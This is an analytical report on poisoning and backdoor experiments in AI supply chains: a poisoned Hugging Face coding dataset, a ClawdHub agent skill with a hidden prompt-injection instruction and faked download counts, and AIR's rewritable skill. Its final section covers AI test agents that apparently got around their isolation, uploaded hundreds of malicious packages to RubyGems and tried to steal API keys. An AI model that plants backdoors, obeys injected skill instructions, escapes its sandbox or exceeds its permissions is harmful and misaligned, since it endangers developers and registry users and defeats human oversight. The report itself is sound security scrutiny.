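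The company also described the stakes differently to different audiences. Huynh and Hardouin wrote that the consequences of poisoned models were potentially enormous and imagined a hostile state "shaking entire democracies". Huynh told Vice that the consequences of his own model were minor. Both statements could be true, because a state could plant many falsehoods in a far more popular model. But the advertisement relied on the larger danger, and an experiment with one altered fact and about 40 downloads provides no evidence of how large that danger is.

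Mithril had altered a copy of a known model, which a user can detect without AICert by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with the original's. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from a non-profit that works on software security, recommends hashes and digital signatures to make up for the lack of reliable information about where models come from. AICert would have been most useful against a publisher who lied about how it had trained its own model. A certificate might have exposed Mithril's copy too, but neither certificates nor hashes protect a user who does not check them.

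### From a demonstration to "an actual attack"

MITRE sorts the cases in its catalogue into incidents and exercises, and classifies PoisonGPT as an exercise, the same label it gives Microsoft's tests of its own internal services. The label therefore separates researchers from real attackers, but does not distinguish tests that the owner authorised from tests on strangers. The target entry is more informative, because it names "HuggingFace Users" rather than the company. The record cites only Mithril's article. It repeats the 0.1% figure as a sign that such behaviour can be hard to detect, without mentioning that ToxiGen tests for hate speech.

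OWASP calls the case "an actual attack" that bypassed "Hugging Face safety features", but Mithril did not describe any safety feature that its model had to pass. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* refers to "false historical facts" and several benchmarks, but Mithril inserted one false fact and used one benchmark. The article also says there were "no red flags", although Mithril's page warned visitors that it did not belong to EleutherAI.

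The case has remained a standard warning partly because clear examples of real attacks were lacking. In September 2025, *PoisonGPT* (2025), an article by the security company Barracuda, still acknowledged no confirmed case of an attacker releasing a poisoned model to the public. The malicious model files already in circulation contained hostile code, not false answers. Barracuda also suggested that a real attacker would avoid a name as obvious as PoisonGPT. Mithril had also avoided that name on the misspelled page, where the model was still called GPT-J-6B.

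## A poisoned dataset left on Hugging Face for six months, 2025–2026

In May 2026 an anonymous author claimed to have tested how long a harmful upload can stay on Hugging Face before someone finds it. PoisonGPT did not show this because Mithril announced its altered model itself. According to *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* (2026), on the blog theguptalog, the author uploaded a small poisoned dataset of programming examples in October 2025 and reported it to Hugging Face in April 2026. In between, the author counted 2,400 downloads and saw no sign that anyone had noticed the backdoor.

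That would be about 60 times as many downloads as PoisonGPT had. However, there is no public confirmation that the dataset ever existed.

### An unverified account

The blog post has no byline. The same text ran on a general news site as Vechron's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*, so the two count as one source. Someone also submitted it to Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where it received one comment. The dataset's page no longer exists, and the picture at the top of the article is an AI-generated mock-up, according to its caption. Hugging Face has made no known statement about the case.

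The author could have supplied evidence, such as saved download figures or the emails from Hugging Face's security team, without putting anyone at risk. The article also leaves out the name of the publishing account, which is part of a dataset's address on the hub. With the full address, people who had downloaded the dataset could recognise it, and other researchers could look for archived copies. Vechron's *I reproduced a Claude Code RCE. The bug pattern is everywhere*, another first-person security article on the same news site, is easier to check because it credits the researcher who found the flaw and gives the software version that fixed it.

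All six monthly download figures are multiples of ten, and they add up to exactly 2,400. Six exact counts would all end in zero only about once in a million times, so the author probably rounded the figures without saying so, which is harmless in itself. The figures also stop in March, although the dataset was online until some time in April, so the true total would be a little higher.

The author says the figures came from Hugging Face's API, which lets other programs query the site. Ordinary dataset pages on Hugging Face, such as the one for *clean_code_data*, show only the last month's downloads. Even if the page had survived, a visitor could not have reconstructed the six-month series from it.

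The account remains unverified, and its author is the only source for every figure about the dataset. The story is plausible given the hub's open uploads and limited scanning, and none of this shows that the author invented it.

### What the author claims to have done

The dataset contained 1,050 short pieces of Python code. The author had copied 1,000 of them from public sites and had built a backdoor into the other 50, just under 5%. These looked like ordinary functions, but if their input contained a certain phrase, they would run part of it as a system command.

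To make the dataset look trustworthy, the author copied the structure, description and tags of a popular dataset and cited that dataset in the documentation. The author described the examples as "filtered for quality, deduplicated, ready for instruction tuning". Like Mithril, the author relied on someone else's reputation, despite Hugging Face's rule against intentionally deceptive content.

Any single download of the dataset was unlikely to cause harm. Downloading it did not run the hostile code. For the backdoor to hurt anyone, someone had to train a model on the examples, and the model had to reproduce the pattern. A developer then had to use the model's suggestion in a program, and an attacker had to send that program the phrase.

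In April 2026 the author reported the dataset through Hugging Face's security form, explaining the backdoor and listing the affected rows. Hugging Face removed the dataset within 48 hours, according to the author, but replied that it had no way to notify people who had downloaded it. When asked whether it was scanning for similar datasets, the company said it was looking into it.

### Checking the claims about Hugging Face

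The author writes that Hugging Face's software library for loading datasets "runs code by default", but this was out of date by the time of the alleged upload. Some older datasets came with a script, a small program that the library had to run to read the data. According to Hugging Face's *huggingface/datasets 2.16.0*, that version began warning users about these scripts, and a later one would require their permission to run them. Hugging Face stopped running the scripts by default in version 2.20.0 and dropped support for them in version 4.0.0.

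Version 4.0.0 was available by 9 July 2025, about three months before the alleged upload. That is the date of *fix(deps): update dependency datasets to v4* (2025), an automatic request on GitHub to update another project. Later in July, a user reported on Hugging Face's issue list that the library had rejected a script while they were following one of the company's tutorials.

Datasets could still run hostile code in some cases. A reply in the forum thread *Dataset scripts are no longer supported* suggests installing an older version of the library, which would restore support for scripts. In July 2026 an attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's own processing machines, partly through a loader that accepted remote code, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). The author was right that datasets could carry dangerous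 code, but wrong about what the current library did on a user's computer.

The author also could not find a way to see sample rows before loading a dataset. Yet Hugging Face's page for clean_code_data shows a preview of its rows, with a link to a larger viewer. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, the hub had disabled the viewer for datasets with scripts after people abused it, but the viewer still worked for common data formats. By the author's description, the poisoned dataset did not need a script, so its page should normally have had a preview. It is odd that someone who published a dataset and tracked it for six months did not know this. The mistake is a reason to treat the account with more caution, though it does not prove the account false.

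The author's criticism of scanning is stronger, though not entirely consistent. The article claims that malicious code in a dataset looks exactly like normal code, but also that a human reviewer would spot this backdoor within 30 seconds. If a person could spot it that quickly, tools that search source code for dangerous commands might have found it too. The author could have tested such tools on the file privately to learn whether Hugging Face had a practical way to catch it.

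### What six months without detection can prove

The article's caption claims that "Nobody noticed", and the author concludes that the platform's infrastructure failed. One dataset is weak evidence of how long such uploads generally stay online.

To see how weak this evidence is, suppose that people find a dataset like this one at a constant average rate of λ per month. The chance that it stays undetected for *t* months is e^(−λ*t*). A common convention is to reject any rate that would give the observed result less than a 5% chance. For six months, the highest rate not rejected satisfies e^(−6λ) = 0.05, so λ is about 0.5 per month. At that rate, the average wait before detection would be two months.

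Even if Hugging Face or its users found poisoned datasets after two months on average, one in twenty would still go unnoticed for six months. This case is therefore consistent with a two-month average, but the average could also be much longer, because the author ended the test before anyone found the dataset.

People are also more likely to write about an experiment like this when it succeeds than when the dataset is removed after a week. If twenty people had tried this and nineteen had been caught, readers might have heard only about the attempt that succeeded.

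Leaving the dataset up for longer would have improved the evidence slowly. Ruling out an average detection time of less than a year would take about three years without detection. Under the same assumptions, six similar datasets left up for one month each would provide as much evidence as one left up for six months. If each attracted the 120 downloads reported for October, there would be 720 downloads in total instead of 2,400. Using six would also show whether the result depended on something peculiar to one dataset, but it would mean deceiving users with six harmful datasets instead of one.

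After the first automatic checks, the remaining months mainly tested whether users or moderators would notice something. A scanner that examines files on arrival returns a result soon afterwards, so the long wait did little to test Hugging Face's automatic checks unless the company improved the scanner and ran it again. The author maintains that this was "a test of infrastructure, not a test of users", much as Wu and Lu claimed to have studied the patching process and not the people in it. But people were the main defence left to test once the dataset had passed the automatic checks.

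### The price of a tighter estimate

Detection may depend more on how many people download the dataset than on how long it stays online. Suppose that each download independently has the same probability, *p*, of leading to a report. The chance of receiving no report after *n* downloads is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*. The table applies that formula to the author's unverified figures.

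| Month | Downloads | Total so far | Highest report rate consistent with no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 120 | 120 | About 1 in 40 |
| November 2025 | 340 | 460 | About 1 in 150 |
| December 2025 | 580 | 1,040 | About 1 in 350 |
| January 2026 | 720 | 1,760 | About 1 in 590 |
| February 2026 | 410 | 2,170 | About 1 in 720 |
| March 2026 | 230 | 2,400 | About 1 in 800 |

The lack of reports in the first month already suggested that at most about 1 in 40 downloads led to a report. Another five months lowered that upper limit to about 1 in 800 and accounted for 2,280 of the 2,400 downloads, or 95% of the exposure.

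The extra months did provide some information. An attacker can expect about 40 downloads before the first report if 1 download in 40 leads to a report, and about 800 if 1 in 800 does. But halving the limit on the report rate requires twice as many downloads, and so twice the exposure. A researcher using this method would need about 3,000 downloads by strangers to show that attackers can expect at least 1,000 before a report.

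The value of the extra precision depends on the decision it was meant to inform. A platform deciding whether to rely on users to catch poisoned data would have had reason to worry after the first month, since forty downloads before a complaint is already a lot if some lead to trained models. The larger total may have made the story more persuasive, but the author could have told Hugging Face about the gap in October or November and let the company decide whether it needed more evidence.

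The rising count may also have attracted further downloads. The author calls download counts a "trust hack" and says that 2,400 downloads make a dataset look vetted. If so, the experiment gave each new visitor a false sign of safety, which grew stronger the longer the dataset stayed up. The author instead attributes the January peak to people starting new projects after the new year. The monthly figures are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

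### Downloads are not readers

These calculations favor the experiment because they treat every download as a chance for someone to find the backdoor. One person may download a dataset many times, and an automated program may fetch it without anybody examining it. The author refers to "the 2,400 people who downloaded it", but the figures count downloads, not people.

Publishers can also inflate download counts. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a malicious repository that copied an OpenAI release and showed more than 200,000 downloads in a day, a number HiddenLayer thought was probably artificial. There is no sign that the dataset's publisher inflated its count, but the HiddenLayer case shows that a download count is weak evidence of who is using a repository.

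If only one download in ten led to a person reading the examples, there were 240 readings. With no reports, the upper bound on the reporting rate would then be about 1 in 80 readings, rather than 1 in 800. Readers may also have looked at only a few rows. If many downloads came from one class or company, they were not independent, which weakens the estimate further.

Someone may also have noticed the backdoor without reporting it. A programmer who finds bad examples in a free dataset can delete it and choose another. The author concedes this in the article, writing "I don't know if anyone ever noticed", which contradicts the claim in the caption. The account shows only that no complaint led to the dataset's removal before the author reported it.

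Researchers can learn something about how long malicious uploads stay online without uploading more themselves. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security research site malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious models. Together they had 2,428 downloads, almost the same as the total reported for the poisoned dataset. All five were still online when malspark counted the downloads on 27 November 2026.

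That is better evidence of a real threat, because the models came from apparent attackers and the researchers put nobody at risk by looking for them. It is less helpful on poisoned training data, because Malspark searched for malware hidden in model files and for instructions that make a coding agent download hostile software. Both are probably easier to search for than examples that teach a model unwanted behaviour. A scan also provides no information about malicious files that it fails to recognise.

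### No one tested whether the poison worked

The author writes that any model trained on the dataset learns the backdoor. This is an assumption, since the author does not mention training any models. The author also admits not knowing how many models other people trained on the data or whether the backdoor ever activated.

An attack using the poisoned dataset could have worked. In July 2026, Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI model* described a test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. She trained an existing model further and found that ten poisoned examples were enough to make it reliably write code that attackers could exploit. The test took about an hour and cost less than $100. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft also discuss how poisoned datasets can lead to hostile code running through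 coding agents in *Trained to betray* (2026).

Fifty examples may therefore have been enough. But the result depends on the model, how its owner trains it and what other data is used. Mixing these 1,050 examples into a collection of a million would have diluted them heavily. Anthropic's experiment with poisoned documents does not resolve this either, because Anthropic trained the models from scratch and did not teach them to write dangerous code.

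A private training run before the upload would have made the public test much easier to judge. If the backdoor had failed in that run, the public test would have shown only that people download flawed examples, but if it had worked, the author would have known that the dataset was dangerous to strangers. Paxton-Fear's costs suggest that one person could have afforded such a run.

### What a harmless marker could have measured

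The poisoned examples also contained an inert marker, a GitHub username that the author put in the descriptions inside the code. The author reasoned that a model that later produced this name had probably learned from the dataset. The account does not identify the username's owner or mention whether the author ever searched for it in a model's output.

The author could have tracked the dataset's use without a backdoor by using harmless examples with an unusual invented name as a marker, counting downloads and checking public models for the name. An invented name would also have given clearer evidence than a real one, which a model might have learned from elsewhere on the web.

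*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a technology journalist who tried something similar on the open web by publishing a page of false claims about their own talent for eating hot dogs. The journalist named real colleagues only with permission. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claims, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Given the speed, the chatbots had probably found the page through a web search rather than in their training data. The test still showed that a false claim could spread into chatbots' answers, and it did so without teaching any of them to write dangerous code.

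A marker would have had limits in the dataset experiment too, because failing to find it would not have shown that nobody had used the data. The author could not have checked models that companies kept private, and a public model might have learned from the examples without ever producing the name.

A harmless marker would also have been a poorer test of vigilance. A reader who found a strange username would have had little reason to report it, so a lack of reports would not have shown how people react to dangerous code. The author could have reduced this problem with a function that displayed a message when it received the trigger phrase. A careful reader would have had the same chance of seeing the hidden condition, and a model that learned the pattern would have produced a nuisance instead of a security hole. Some readers might still have dismissed the function as harmless, and that loss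 of realism has to be weighed against how little the real backdoor showed about readers' vigilance.

### Why the author waited

The stated purpose was to see whether anyone checked the datasets that programmers load by copying a line of code from one project to the next. That purpose helps explain why the author did not warn Hugging Face beforehand, but not why the test lasted six months. The author recalls watching the number of downloads climb "like a scoreboard". The account mentions no planned end date, download limit or arrangement for stopping if someone used the data in a product.

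The precautions the author lists are mostly actions the author avoided. The author did not try to identify downloaders or activate the backdoor in a deployed model, did not sell or share the dataset, and did not post about it while it was online. Staying quiet may have limited downloads, but it also left people who had already downloaded the dataset without a warning.

If Hugging Face did remove the dataset within 48 hours of the report, an earlier report could have ended the exposure almost as quickly. A report at the end of October would have prevented nearly all of the later downloads. The author could also have deleted the poisoned examples and put a warning on the page for returning users before asking for the dataset's removal.

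The author complains, with some justification, that Hugging Face published no warning after removing the dataset. The company did address its users publicly when an attacker breached its own systems in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised them to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. A similar notice about the dataset might have reached some of the dataset's users, even if the company could not contact each downloader.

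The author's own warning was late and incomplete. It appeared on 20 May, three to seven weeks after the report, and did not identify the account that had published the dataset. It included a sample of the hostile code and its trigger phrase. Readers therefore learned how to exploit a program containing the backdoor, while people who had trained models on the data may never have seen the article. The author could have described the problem publicly without printing the trigger.

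### The author's demands

The article ends with four changes its author wants Hugging Face to make. One is an explicit warning before a dataset runs code, but the library had already gone further by ending support for dataset scripts in 2025. The demand for retroactive notification is more persuasive, because removing a dataset does not help people who already have a copy. However, the author could have discovered that gap by asking the company, or by reporting a dataset on the day of its upload.

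The author also wants download counts to be private or delayed, because public real-time counts encourage manipulation. HiddenLayer's case supports this concern, but a delay would not correct a false count. Hiding the counts would also make it harder for outsiders to estimate how many people a malicious upload had reached, as malspark did.

The remaining demand is that users be able to see ten random examples before loading a dataset. Previews already show some examples, but not necessarily random ones. Even a random sample would have offered limited protection here. With 50 poisoned examples among 1,050, a sample of ten would have missed all of them about 61% of the time. A user would have needed to read about 60 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, and would then have had to recognise the problem.

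The author also reports finding three more datasets with similar names, from accounts with no other activity. The author had not downloaded them, so did not know whether they were safe. The article does not mention reporting them to Hugging Face.

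## A harmless backdoor in an agent skill marketplace, 2026

In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill with a hidden instruction on ClawdHub, a marketplace for an AI assistant then called Clawdbot. He faked more than 4,000 downloads to push it to the top of the rankings. When developers ran the skill, their computers contacted his server and displayed a warning. O'Reilly avoided the worst feature of the reported Hugging Face dataset, a working backdoor left online for months, but he still manipulated a public ranking and ran a command on strangers' machines under false pretences.

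The software engineer Peter Steinberger had released Clawdbot in November 2025. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January at Anthropic's request, and it was OpenClaw by the end of the month. ClawdHub became ClawHub.

### What a skill could do on a user's computer

Clawdbot ran on the user's own computer and took requests through messaging apps such as Telegram. It could run system commands, change files and send data over the internet. VirusTotal (2026) warned that a security failure could affect the entire system unless the user isolated Clawdbot.

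An agent reads a skill's text as guidance, so a skill's author can run a command on someone's computer by asking the agent to run it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, where a language model follows text from an outsider as if it came from the user.

O'Reilly told The Stack, a technology news site, that people could no longer check such software by reading it, because the outcome depends on how the AI interprets the text. His test does not support so strong a claim. The hidden instruction was ordinary text that anyone could have read by opening one of the skill's files, but ClawdHub's website did not display all of those files. In *What Would Elon Do?*, the notes to a later version of the skill, O'Reilly himself (writing as orlyjamie, 2026) told users always to read the source files before installing.

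### How the test worked

O'Reilly called the skill "What Would Elon Do?" and advertised it as a way to think and make decisions like Elon Musk. He put the instruction in a supporting file that visitors to ClawdHub would not see. He registered a web address that looked like ClawdHub's and set up a server there to record incoming requests.

Next he inflated the download count. ClawdHub counted every request for a skill as a download, including repeat requests from the same person, so a short script could raise the number as far as he liked. The site also encouraged users to sort skills by popularity. MITRE (2026) dates the test to 26 January and reports that the skill had over 4,000 downloads within an hour, which does not mean 4,000 people downloaded it.

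When someone used the skill, the agent found the hidden instruction and asked for permission to run a command that contacted O'Reilly's lookalike address. If the user agreed, the server logged the request and a message appeared: "YOU JUST GOT PWNED (harmlessly.)", as quoted in 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. "Pwned" is slang for hacked.

### Sixteen developers in eight hours

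The most detailed figures come from Lier's *The #1 Downloaded ClawdBot Skill Was a Backdoor*, an AI-assisted blog post that also promotes a tool for building skills. It reports that 16 developers in seven countries ran the skill within eight hours. The post quotes O'Reilly's statement on Reddit that he had inflated the download count past 4,000 and watched developers from seven countries run commands. The Stack, which interviewed him, also gives seven countries. The figures of 16 developers and eight hours are less certain because they do not appear in the quotation.

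All the figures on real users come from O'Reilly's server log. Sixteen is a modest number for someone who wanted to show a serious danger, which makes exaggeration less likely. However, the log doesn't show who made each request or why, so a security analyst who ran the skill in an isolated test would look the same as a developer who trusted it.

O'Reilly then cancelled the experiment. The Stack does not give his reason, so he may have set a limit beforehand or stopped because he had the result he wanted. Either way, stopping early was sensible, because the first few executions had already shown that the instruction worked on strangers' computers, and at two an hour, a week online would have produced more than 300.

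### What the false download count showed

O'Reilly presented the test as evidence that people mistake popularity for safety. They may well do so, but his experiment had no control, so it couldn't show why developers chose the skill with the inflated download count. They might have chosen it for its rank, for the joke in its name, or because they were trying everything available for a fashionable new assistant. In the notes to the later version, O'Reilly concluded from the same result that anyone can inflate download counts and that a catchy name attracts users.

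He could have separated these explanations by publishing several similar skills without hidden instructions, inflating the download counts of some, and comparing how many people installed each. That would still have misled users about popularity, but nobody would have run an unexpected command. There were 16 executions against 4,000 displayed downloads, or one for every 250, which is a reason for some caution about how much a high rank influences users.

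O'Reilly could have confirmed the flaw in the counter without a live audience. A few dozen repeated requests for an ordinary skill of his own would have shown that ClawdHub did not check for duplicates. Under CISA's advice to exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to confirm it, he would have stopped there. Instead, he continued until his skill ranked first, which pushed honest authors' skills down the list and gave false information to every visitor who looked at the ranking, including people who never installed his skill.

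Researchers could also show that dangerous skills existed without adding their own. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 public skills, identified 49 that were likely malicious, including one that collected full credit card details. But an audit of files cannot show how users choose between skills or respond to permission requests. A live test could have provided some evidence about both if O'Reilly had designed it to measure them.

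### The permission people gave

Everyone in O'Reilly's log had clicked to allow the command, but that was not informed consent. The address in the request resembled the marketplace's own, so a user could reasonably take the command for routine communication with ClawdHub.

O'Reilly himself told The Stack that people see so many permission requests that by the tenth they have stopped reading them. If he is right, that is another reason not to treat a click on "Allow" as consent.

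The lookalike address had a legitimate purpose, because a real attacker would use one and an obviously suspicious address would have made the permission request seem more protective than it is. But the experiment could not measure how well the request protected people, because users who refused sent nothing to the server. The log would have looked the same whether 16 of 17 users agreed or 16 of 500.

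According to the notes to the later version, the original skill sent only an anonymous ping (a minimal message) to count executions and never collected user data. But any ordinary web request reveals the sender's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. O'Reilly presumably used these addresses to tell which countries the developers were in. He may have discarded the addresses at once, but he must have processed some information about the developers' locations.

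The on-screen message was the best part of the design, because each person who ran the skill learned of the test immediately. They still had no reliable assurance that the stranger who had just taken control of their computer had done no harm, so a cautious developer would have had to inspect the files and perhaps replace passwords. Anyone who downloaded the skill without running it saw no message.

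### The reply from a hobby project

Steinberger did not answer 404 Media's request for comment. O'Reilly told the site that Steinberger responded immediately when he reported flaws and had begun repairs. O'Reilly said he had also submitted some fixes himself. This does not show whether Steinberger knew about the planted skill before it went online.

The Stack quotes a post in which Steinberger complained about the abuse he received for giving away a "hobby project". He wrote that people treated it like a multimillion-dollar business, that security researchers were demanding payment, and that he could barely buy a small computer with his sponsors' money. He added that the software was unfinished and less than three months old, and that most non-technical people should not install it. He was responding to security criticism in general, so the post is not evidence of what he thought of O'Reilly's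 test.

He had a fair point about resources, since a single developer cannot inspect every upload as a large company might. O'Reilly's offer of fixes was also more considerate than the University of Minnesota's use of kernel reviewers' time. But the project had over 114,000 stars on GitHub by 30 January, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, and its users faced the same risk whether or not its creator was paid. That risk was a good reason to warn them publicly about the marketplace, which O'Reilly could have done without running anything on their computers.

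The test's effect on ClawHub's defences is uncertain. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the marketplace's later scanning to findings published in February about real malicious campaigns. O'Reilly's fixes may still have helped with particular flaws.

### A research test reported as malware

O'Reilly later published a disarmed version of the skill. According to its notes, it is a security demonstration that runs no commands, collects no data and makes no network requests. ClawKit, a separate index of skills, lists a copy as "Official Verified", though the same page includes a warning that ClawKit checks descriptive information about skills but not what they do when they run. The label did no harm because the copy was inert. If an index had kept the original, its users could have kept running the hidden instruction after O'Reilly ended his test.

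The original skill had also reached security companies. Chang, Narajala and Habler, writing for Cisco, ran it with OpenClaw and examined it with a scanner their team had built, which produced nine findings, two of them critical. They called the skill "functionally malware" and reported "active data exfiltration" (unauthorised data transfer), but did not mention that a researcher had made the skill as a test.

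Chang and colleagues' technical description was mostly sound, since the skill did tell the agent to bypass its safety rules and contact the author's server. A scanner is right to flag such a skill because it can't detect that the author intends nothing worse. Their interpretation was weaker, because a request that counts executions is very different from the theft of passwords. They also used the skill's false top rank to show that malicious people could manufacture popularity, although a researcher had manufactured this example. They were announcing their scanner in the same article, and presenting the skill as malware advertised the scanner better than presenting it as someone else's demonstration would have.

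Later accounts were less accurate. AI Productivity wrote that Cisco's researchers had created the skill. PolySwarm, a malware analysis company, discussed it among the skills of a real criminal campaign and cited a Reddit post. HackerNoob.tips described O'Reilly's payload as deliberately benign, but wrote a few sentences later that the same skill silently sent data to attackers.

The most serious claim came from the security company GoPlus, in a statement relayed by the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. GoPlus said that "What Would Elon Do" stole login keys, cryptocurrency wallet keys and browser cookies, gave attackers remote control and caused financial losses. Coinlive provides no sample of the code and identifies no victim. The claim conflicts with O'Reilly's account and with MITRE's classification of the skill as a proof of concept. Coinlive describes the skill as the one that once topped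 ClawHub's rankings, which was O'Reilly's, so it doesn't seem to be describing a malicious copy released under the same name.

Coinlive may have merged two stories. The same article mentions 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub. SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills* links that figure to a report by the Chinese security company Antiy on a separate campaign. The skills in that campaign did install malware.

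Because of this confusion, a developer who had run O'Reilly's skill and later read Coinlive's version would have had good reason to replace every password and move any cryptocurrency. Analysts may also count the skill as an attack, much as research samples distort malware counts on model hubs. O'Reilly's notes on the disarmed copy help only readers who find them. He could have published the original's hash so that investigators could tell his file from a malicious imitation.

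### Real malicious skills within days

OpenSourceMalware (2026) found the first malicious skills in the marketplace on 27 January, one day after MITRE's date for O'Reilly's experiment. There were 28 by 29 January, and attackers added another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. Koi, a security company, found 341 in its own audit.

The dates alone do not show that O'Reilly inspired anyone. According to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, the number of new skills published each day was flat until mid-January, then rose exponentially into the hundreds by early February. A marketplace that attracts many new users will also attract criminals, and malicious skills had been accumulating in other public registries before his test.

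The attackers' methods also differed from O'Reilly's. He had hidden his instruction where the agent would find it, while their skills posed mainly as cryptocurrency trading tools and persuaded users to run commands that installed password-stealing software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*, all 386 skills in the larger group used the same control server. This points to an organised operation, whose organisers could have prepared it before 26 January or put it together quickly afterwards.

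O'Reilly's work makes the download counts from that campaign weak evidence of how many people the attackers reached. Infosecurity Magazine reports almost 7,000 downloads for the skills of the most popular malicious account, and Security Affairs' *MoltBot Skills exploited to distribute 400+ malware packages in days* adds that some of them became among the most downloaded on the platform. Unless Steinberger had repaired the counter by then, the attackers could have produced those numbers with a script.

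Security Affairs also reports that most of the malicious skills stayed online after researchers notified ClawHub, and that its maintainer admitted the registry could not be secured. O'Reilly was therefore right to warn that the marketplace did not protect its users, but that does not mean he needed sixteen developers to run his command before he could give that warning.

### A larger test with a rewritable web page

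In June 2026 the security company AIR ran a similar experiment, which it claimed was far larger. The Hacker News (2026) reported that AIR made a skill that supposedly built web pages with a Google design tool. AIR submitted the skill to a collection with about 36,000 GitHub stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. The skill then appeared to have the collection's stars as its own. AIR also bought an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

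The skill told agents to follow setup instructions on a website that AIR controlled. At first the link led to Google's genuine documentation, and the skill passed every scanner AIR tried. After many people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script that sent the user's email address to AIR. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, but nobody has independently confirmed this, and the company was about to launch its own managed skill marketplace.

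AIR exposed a different weakness from the one O'Reilly used. Cisco's scanner could find O'Reilly's instruction because it was inside the skill, whereas AIR kept the later instructions on a page outside it. But AIR could have shown this on a single test machine by scanning the skill, changing the page and running the skill again. Trail of Bits, another security company, had bypassed several of the same scanners three weeks earlier.

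The Hacker News calls AIR's payload harmless by design, but that description is generous because the payload collected email addresses. An email address identifies a person, and a company that sells security products has an obvious use for a list of people who need them. AIR could also have used the addresses to warn every affected user, as O'Reilly did automatically with an on-screen message.

AIR's design carried another risk because its skill sent agents to a page whose owner could rewrite it at any time, whereas O'Reilly's command made a single request. The script AIR served did little damage, but anyone who broke into the website, or bought the address after AIR gave it up, could have sent hostile instructions to agents that still used the skill.

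### Package names that nobody had claimed

Older experiments of this type used package registries. In *Dependency Confusion* (2021), the security researcher Alex Birsan described how companies' internal software relied on private packages whose names nobody had registered publicly. He uploaded packages with the same names to public registries such as npm and PyPI. Some companies' systems fetched his packages instead of the private ones, often because he had given his higher version numbers. His code sent him the username, computer name and current folder from machines at more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft.

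Birsan collected more information than O'Reilly reports collecting, but he had a much better claim to permission. He wrote that every company he targeted had agreed to security testing, either privately or through a bug bounty programme, in which a company publishes rules for outside testers and pays them for reporting flaws. That permission did not cover the registries that hosted his packages, or an unrelated programmer who installed one by accident. The packages' unusual names made such accidents less likely, since few people outside a company would have had reason to request them.

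A study in August 2026 applied a similar idea to documentation written for AI systems. Websites use llms.txt files to direct language models to their most useful material. Some of these files mentioned packages that did not exist on the public registries. The researchers registered those names and received signals from large companies, which suggests that people or agents there had tried to install what the files recommended.

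The danger in this case already existed, because anybody could have registered the names and supplied malware to whoever followed the instructions. By registering the names first, the researchers kept criminals from using them. O'Reilly's skill offered no such protection, because nobody was looking for it until he published and promoted it.

Researchers can register a package name without publishing code that reports back to them. An empty package blocks an attacker equally well, and the registry's download count gives a rough idea of demand, as it did for the nonexistent package that ChatGPT recommended. However, an empty package cannot show which companies are affected. That information is useful if the researchers warn those companies, although they could also have asked each website's owner to correct the file, which would have stopped further installations without identifying anyone.

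## AI laboratories' test agents on live package registries and repositories, 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents under training or testing put harmful material on public services that no researcher had chosen to plant. OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of packages to one registry and broke into Hugging Face. An Anthropic model published malware on PyPI and, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. The agents could reach the internet because someone had misconfigured their isolation, because they had got around it or, in AISI's test, because the testers had deliberately allowed it.

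None of these organisations was measuring how well strangers detect hostile code, so disclosure would not have spoiled a result. But they could not disclose what their agents had done until they discovered it themselves, which took days in some cases and months in others.

### Unexplained packages on RubyGems

RubyGems is the main public registry for the programming language Ruby. On 11 May new accounts began flooding it with packages, and the next day its maintainers stopped accepting new users. The Hacker News (2026) quoted Maciej Mensfeld, who works on the registry's security, describing a "major malicious attack". He said most of the packages targeted RubyGems itself, though some carried exploits. Nobody outside OpenAI knew who was responsible.

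Registry status notices copied by IsDown (2026), an outage-tracking service, show that staff had blocked the accounts and removed more than 500 packages by early on 13 May. Registration reopened on 16 May. According to Dünya's *OpenAI ajanları sınırı aştı 500’den fazla zararlı paket kaldırıldı*, existing users could still publish and download in the meantime. The four-day closure therefore mainly affected new users, while the registry's staff had to do the clean-up.

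The packages puzzled the people who analysed them. The security company Socket found that the packages collected council calendars, agendas and similar papers from three London boroughs, many of them already public. RubyDoc.info, a site that produces documentation for Ruby packages, was a second victim because the agents also ran code on its servers.

One dangerous attempt came on 12 May, when the agents tried to use a previously unknown flaw to steal other people's API keys, which developers use to publish packages. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* quotes researchers who confirmed with the RubyGems team that the method could have worked in certain circumstances. The team found no evidence that anyone had used it successfully.

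Those researchers belonged to the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit that investigates how AI agents behave. On 11 September they publicly attributed the uploads to OpenAI. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The agents had also opened 49 of the same files as OpenAI agents that had misused a little-known German wiki. OpenAI confirmed its role to the Wall Street Journal that day, according to CNA (2026).

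RubyGems was more cautious, saying it could not prove from its own data that AI agents had made the packages, according to Dünya. It removed more than 500 packages, while the researchers counted over 2,000. TechRadar attributes the larger figure to RubyGems, but it comes from the researchers' report.
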